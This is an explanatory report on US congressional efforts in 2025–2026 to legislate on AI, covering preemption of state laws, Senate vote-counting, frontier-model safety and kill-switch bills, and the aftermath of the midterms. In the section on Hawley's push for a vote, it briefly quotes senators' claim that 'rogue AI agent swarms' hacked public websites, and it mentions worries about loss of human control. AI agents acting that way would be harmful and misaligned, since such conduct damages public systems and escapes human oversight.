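Leading the Future made one large bet. It spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, which had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Stan also cites a Fortune tally showing that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI and cryptocurrency groups, which together spent $250 million. White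 finds that they won the races that were never in doubt, but that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

The results are weaker evidence than Public First suggested when it called them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Republicans did badly in general, and Democrats gained at least 262 state legislative seats on the same day, so many of these candidates would probably have lost even without the AI industry's support. Candidates supported by Public First also lost, which makes it harder to blame the defeats on voters' dislike of light regulation. To separate the effect of the industry's money from that of the party's wider losses, researchers would need to compare Republicans in similar districts who did and did not receive the money.

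Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. Sam Altman, whose company's president helped fund the network, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

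## Can Congress pass such a law, and what stopped it in 2026?

Congress has the legal power to enact almost everything in the White House framework. It did not in 2026, mainly because Republicans needed Democratic votes and could not offer terms that enough Democrats would accept. Agreement was already difficult in March, when the argument was about state laws, children and copyright. It became harder in September, when warnings from inside the AI industry turned attention to the safety of the most capable models and Trump rejected new rules for them.

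### The legal power

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states and over copyright. An AI model trained in California and sold in Ohio is clearly part of interstate commerce. Congress also wrote the fair use factors into the Copyright Act, so it could change them or declare whether AI training qualifies as fair use.

The main legal limit on preemption is that Congress cannot simply forbid state legislatures to pass a law, as the Supreme Court ruled in a 2018 case about sports betting. A preemption clause must be worded to regulate private parties, for instance by giving them a right to act without state interference. The justices thought the 1978 airline law met this test because it in effect gave airlines such a right. An AI law could probably meet it too, by giving developers a right to build models without state rules.

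Discussing the administration's new AI action plan at a Washington think tank in July 2025, Kratsios said preemption would be mostly up to Congress, "in their court instead of ours", according to Axios. He has been right so far, since Trump's later executive order and lawsuits have not produced a ruling that strikes down a state AI law. Shortly before Trump signed the order, Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) predicted that it would have "far less teeth than legislation".

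On copyright, Kratsios said there was "not a lot the executive branch can do" about fair use because the courts were interpreting it. He thought Congress could try to address the issue, although it was controversial. The administration later moved away from both views when it asked Congress in March 2026 to stay out of the dispute and when the Justice Department argued OpenAI's side in court that September.

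### Counting to 60

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Republicans held 53 seats in 2026, so a bill that all of them supported still needed seven votes from Democrats or the independents who sit with them. Each Republican who voted no raised that number by one. If Hawley, Blackburn and three other Republicans opposed a bill, its sponsors would need 12 such votes.

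The Ratepayer Protection Act shows how hard it was to find even seven Democratic votes. Just four Senate Democrats voted for it, although it only asked states to consider a standard. A bill that overrides state laws would start with more Republican opponents, and Democrats would have to accept more.

A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the House, and the majority party's leaders decide which bills get a vote. But the 2025 budget bill that contained the moratorium passed the House by one vote, so a few Republicans who share Chip Roy's view of preemption could defeat a bill without Democratic support.

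### Why a bigger bill is not always easier to pass

Kratsios planned to make preemption acceptable by combining it with popular measures such as child safety rules. A package like this can pass if it wins over more legislators than it drives away, which depends on whether they care more about the parts they want or the parts they dislike.

Suppose a bill that only preempts state laws has 50 votes in the Senate. Adding a duty of care for chatbot developers wins seven senators who want one and loses three who fear lawsuits, for a total of 54. Adding Blackburn's rule that unauthorized training is not fair use then wins two and loses six. The bill is back at 50 votes, and AI companies that might have supported it are lobbying against it.

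The numbers are invented to illustrate a real conflict. A strict copyright section would please Blackburn and Hawley but contradict the White House, while leaving copyright out would remove one reason for either senator to accept preemption. Each added subject can also bring in another committee. In the Senate, Commerce handles most technology bills and Judiciary handles copyright, so a combined bill could need both chairs' cooperation.

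A bill on preemption alone would still face disagreement, because even supporters of preemption differ on how much they want. "What's the level? Where is the level?" asked Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming who favors some federal preemption, in an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). She said the answer was "not really all that agreed upon".

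### The defense bill as another route

Legislators can also attach a contested measure to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the military policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A senator who objects to the added measure then has to vote against the whole defense bill to stop it.

Republican leaders considered doing this with preemption in late 2025. They also considered combining it with rules on children's online safety, according to a Politico report cited in Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). Trump publicly urged Congress to act, as Fisher Phillips' *Congress again drops bid to block state AI laws* recounts.

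But legislators were wary of banning state laws before a national framework existed. They feared deepfakes and AI-assisted scams would spread unchecked, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. Congressional leaders gave up on the clause in early December 2025.

Supporters of this method tend to overlook that the leaders of the armed services committees want their bill to pass, and so have a strong reason to remove anything that might lose votes. An unrelated clause gets through most easily when few members care about it, and by late 2025 a great many cared about preemption. The framework was partly a response to their objection, since it at least described the federal rules that might accompany a ban on state rules.

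### Spring and the June order

When the framework appeared in March, Kratsios hoped for a law within the year. By 13 April, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) was describing "long odds" for one. Congress had to deal with the Iran war and fund the government, and the approaching midterm elections left less time for everything else. Negotiating a long bill with the other party takes months, and both parties become less willing to give each other a victory as an election gets closer. Republicans also had no agreed text to vote on at this stage.

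On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of the most powerful AI models. Two days later, Obernolte and Trahan published their Great American AI Act, the main House draft, which instead called for compulsory audits.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department manages the voluntary reviews and had used them by early October for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had encouraged this kind of oversight behind the scenes. So the administration was doing more about frontier models than Trump's public statements suggested.

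Voluntary reviews can work well while companies want the government's goodwill, and the government can start them without Congress. But a company can decline, and a future president can end the program by executive order. An executive order also cannot give companies relief from state laws, which was the main thing the White House wanted from Congress. The reviews probably also made legislation seem less urgent to Republicans who wanted some check on these models but did not want to oppose Trump.

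### September's warnings

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democrats who had helped release the June draft, pressed for faster action on Obernolte and Trahan's bill, now named the FRONTIER Act. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he wanted a House committee to take up the bill in September and to add language on containing AI systems, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

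In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that the companies' products posed existential risks. Basu reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were also calling to slow the race. These warnings were harder for Congress to dismiss than earlier ones because the people making them stood to lose money if the government acted.

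The framework gave Republicans little help in responding. The White House had asked only that national security agencies learn to understand frontier models and consult their developers. In March this had seemed a minor gap beside the disputes over children and copyright. By mid-September, frontier models were the main subject of the debate, and legislators were turning to other bills:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
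|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | John Thune (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D), with Ted Cruz (R) | Make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Create an Energy Department program to test advanced AI, including for loss of human control |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and preempt state laws on AI development for three years |
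| House kill-switch bill | Nathaniel Moran (R) and Ted Lieu (D) | Make powerful models include a shutdown mechanism, and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use |
| AI Safety Board bill | Mark Warner (D) and Brian Schatz (D) | Set enforceable standards, and give a new federal board access to models at least 45 days before release |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing his own kill-switch bill in the Senate, and that senators expected none of the bills to advance. Supporters of regulation had a long list of bills but had not settled on one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that none seemed to have a critical mass of support.

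### The Thune–Klobuchar talks

The bill by Thune and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had the best chance of reaching the Senate floor because Thune, as majority leader, decided what the Senate voted on. It built on a bill the two had advanced out of committee in the previous Congress. Cruz, whose committee would have to approve it, was also working on it.

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, but still called it the most likely vehicle for action that year.

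Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations, but Cruz could hardly claim bipartisan agreement there without her. She had publicly opposed a light-touch approach and called for strong federal standards with independent testing. She also opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

This revived the argument about state laws. Cruz insisted that federal standards on advanced AI "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Cantwell objected to trading preemption for a weak standard but did not rule out preemption itself, so a deal was possible in principle. However, a standard strong enough for her might have been too strong for some Republicans, and each Republican vote lost would have required another Democratic vote.

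The talks were at a standstill by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January, and that he was "frustrated by that."

### Hawley's push for a vote

Hawley and Blumenthal already had a text, the bill they had introduced the year before, but they needed the leaders of Congress to schedule a vote. In a letter that Solender quotes, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public websites had removed any doubt about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

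Hawley avoided attacking the administration. He told Roll Call it was good that officials were already doing some testing informally, but he wanted to "firm it up so we know that it's going to be done going forward". This is a sensible argument for a statute even if the voluntary reviews are working well, because companies could stop agreeing to them. By the end of the month, Hawley had also called in a Washington Post op-ed for mandatory national security testing before a model's release.

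His bill did not have the same level of support from Thune as Thune's own bill. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not see "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote", citing limited time and other priorities. Most Republican senators apparently did not yet consider the issue urgent. Several told Roll Call that the conference had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its weekly policy lunch on 15 September.

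### Johnson, Sacks and the case for waiting

Speaker Johnson was the main obstacle in the House. He told NBC that he would recall members and hold a vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution", but warned against adopting rules that Congress did not yet understand. He then signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft had been public since early June, and a committee could have spent the summer amending it, which would have addressed the reasonable concern about legislating in a panic. Johnson also made a stronger claim that did not depend on timing. AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", he said, and could slow down by themselves if they thought it necessary. He rejected a pause on the grounds that the United States would lose its lead over China.

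Sacks, who was no longer on the White House staff, made the same argument. According to Basu, he thought companies worried about the pace could slow down on their own without using the government to restrain their competitors. Other Trump allies suspected that the leading companies wanted regulations that would protect their own position.

The suspicion is reasonable, since established companies have often benefited from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. The advice that one company slow down on its own is less convincing. If Anthropic delayed a model by six months and OpenAI did not, Anthropic would lose customers and investors while the danger from OpenAI's model remained. The companies might prefer to slow down together, but agreeing to hold back their products could violate antitrust law.

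Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Depending on its terms, an exemption could make voluntary restraint more practical, but it would not bind a company that refused to join, or one in China.

Solender notes that crises have sometimes produced bipartisan laws. After the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Congress passed major bills on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. President Joe Biden supported all three. In September 2026 the president called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Republicans who wanted to respond to the warnings had to oppose their own party's leader, who could also veto any bill they passed.

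### The White House meeting of 29 September

Johnson had wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies to meet and work out a common approach. On 29 September Trump, Johnson and several Cabinet members had lunch at the White House with a group that included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Afterwards Johnson praised a statement of principles from the industry. Asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

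The White House then released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump and the executives had signed. According to Roll Call, it makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and lists specific steps. It also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Like the electricity pledge in March, it was a voluntary promise, presented by the administration while Congress was considering binding rules. If Republicans later wanted to turn part of it into law, the sentence on codification at least gave them a text that Trump had already signed.

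On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass the AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate but that any senator can block. The bill would require frontier developers to adopt safety plans and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Schatz asked whether companies heading toward "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

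Cruz's objection was enough to block the bill. He said it would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power, that he wanted a role for "independent judges", and that any federal standard had to deal with state laws. He also said that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". That complaint was fair, because the bill did not yet have a number and no committee had examined it.

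One objection was enough to block Warner's request, so its failure doesn't show how much support there was for regulation. Cruz was not opposed to all federal rules for frontier models. He objected to who would enforce them and to the lack of a preemption clause.

The day before, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) had called a "relatively toothless" electricity measure the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election. The Senate blocked that measure on 30 September.

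### The "super intelligence" task force

Trump then set up a "super intelligence" task force, with 120 days to do its work. One of its co-chairs is Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Curi describes the group as divided between officials who want some oversight and others, including Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who fear that oversight would slow development or reduce competition. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the new AI czar, was supposed to coordinate the task force's work.

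Kupor defended the lack of legislation by arguing that fixed rules would soon be obsolete and could have unintended consequences. This is a real problem in a field where models improve every few months. Congress usually solves it by setting a goal in law and letting an agency update the details, but in March the White House had asked Congress not to create an agency that could do that for AI. A preemption clause would also be a fixed rule, and it would stop states from adjusting their own laws as the technology changed.

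Kupor and other officials also believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law, which can punish companies for misleading investors. That gives companies a reason to be honest about an audit, but a company may comply with securities law by accurately telling investors that a model is dangerous, without making the model any safer.

Kupor suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among existing agencies, much as the White House had proposed in its framework. If the task force began work around the start of October, its 120 days would end around the start of February 2027, after the new Congress took office.

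### New divisions among Republicans

Cruz and Obernolte had been among the industry's most useful allies on state laws, and Hawley had been one of its main opponents. All three wanted some federal rules on frontier models, although Hawley wanted stricter ones than Cruz. Thune, a party leader not previously known as a critic of the industry, was sponsoring a bill on testing. Trump, Sacks and Johnson opposed new requirements.

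A Republican's view of preemption therefore no longer reliably indicated his view of AI safety. Cruz could support testing rules and preemption in the same bill. A conservative who wanted states to keep their powers might oppose that bill because of the preemption clause, even if he worried about dangerous models.

Tillis, who had cast the only vote for the moratorium in 2025, took a position between these groups. He rejected Trump's description of the issue as a hoax but wanted companies to design the first rules, in what he called "a kind of Manhattan Project". Congress could then write some of those rules into law. His proposal was similar to the Joint Commitment, except that he also wanted consequences for companies that broke the rules.

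Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, moved furthest from Trump's position. Rogers was an ally of Trump, but he said a new warning from Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up. He was running in a swing state, so he may also have been responding to voters. He evidently thought he could disagree with Trump about this during a close campaign.

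The change also made a deal on the framework harder to reach. The White House had offered child safety rules and protection from higher electricity bills in return for preemption. After September, many Democrats and a few Republicans also wanted strong rules for frontier models. Trump would not offer those, so Cantwell and other Democrats had little reason to give up state laws such as California's, which at least required the largest developers to disclose their safety plans.

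### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a license, whereas the Obernolte–Trahan draft had required auditors to have one. The government could block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

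That test is hard to meet. If government experts thought there was a one-in-ten chance that a model would help someone build a biological weapon within two years, most people would want to delay its release, but a judge might not consider the risk imminent. Still, the draft would let the government stop a release in at least some cases, which no federal agency could have done under the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Requiring proof in court would also make it harder for officials to block a company's model for political reasons.

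Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. After the criticism, the company said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Sacks's allies could cite the episode as evidence that a leading company wanted to write its own rules. But the draft's content does not fit their theory very well, because a company hoping to burden smaller rivals would probably have asked for stricter licensing and easier ways to block models.

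The leak did not resolve the disagreement in Congress. Even a company that wanted federal safety rules and had a strong interest in avoiding separate rules in 50 states had not found preemption language its usual allies would accept.

### After the midterms

On 3 November Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate, and they will take control in January 2027. In a letter published on 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats after winning in states such as Kansas, Mississippi and Texas (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). They would then need four Republican votes to reach 60, whereas Republicans had needed seven Democratic votes.

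Overriding a veto would be much harder because it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and dozens of House Republicans to vote against Trump. Basu predicted in September that there would probably be no agreement on federal AI regulation until early 2029, whichever party won Congress. That was one journalist's judgment, but the difficulty of an override supports it as long as Trump remains opposed. He might still sign a narrower bill, particularly if it resembled the commitments he had already signed.

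Democrats had their own plans. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen, a Maryland senator challenging Schumer for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks their products create. In March the White House had warned Congress against "open-ended liability", at least in rules for children. Hickenlooper asked both candidates for a "day-one plan". He also suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would improve themselves with little human control.

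Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating how to set up guardrails quickly. A select committee could give senators more expertise, but it could also delay a bill if the existing committees refused to give up their authority. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that Democrats were concentrating on the most serious dangers. They seemed unlikely to begin with overriding state laws, the part of the framework the White House cared about most.

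Voters gave lawmakers a reason to act. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, so many of those voters may have been thinking about a data center proposed nearby rather than chatbots or frontier models.

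Hickok and Rotenberg also note that Democrats did not pass a broad AI law the last time they controlled the Senate. In 2023 Schumer held nine closed-door forums on AI, and bills on deceptive election content, high-risk AI systems and personal data later failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed to the failure, because the public had little understanding of the proposals. Either explanation suggests that a new majority alone would not be enough to pass a law.

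### The position in early December

The election gave Republicans a reason to act during the lame-duck session, since in January they would lose control of committees and the schedule. But they still needed at least seven Democratic senators, who could expect more influence over the text if they waited a month. A Democrat might have accepted a deal in December to get some safety rules sooner, or because Trump could veto a stronger bill later. By early December, no such deal had been publicly reported, and neither chamber had passed the broad national law that the White House had requested.

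The defense bill remained the most obvious way to pass an AI measure before January. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill by mid-October. But the disputes reported that fall over AI in the bill concerned the antitrust exemption and exports of advanced chips.

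In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, a column published on 17 November, former Kansas Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged legislators to keep chip export controls out of the defense bill, arguing that they would harm the American chip industry. Supporters of a "clean" bill could make a similar case against a preemption clause, which would be at least as divisive and have even less to do with the armed forces.
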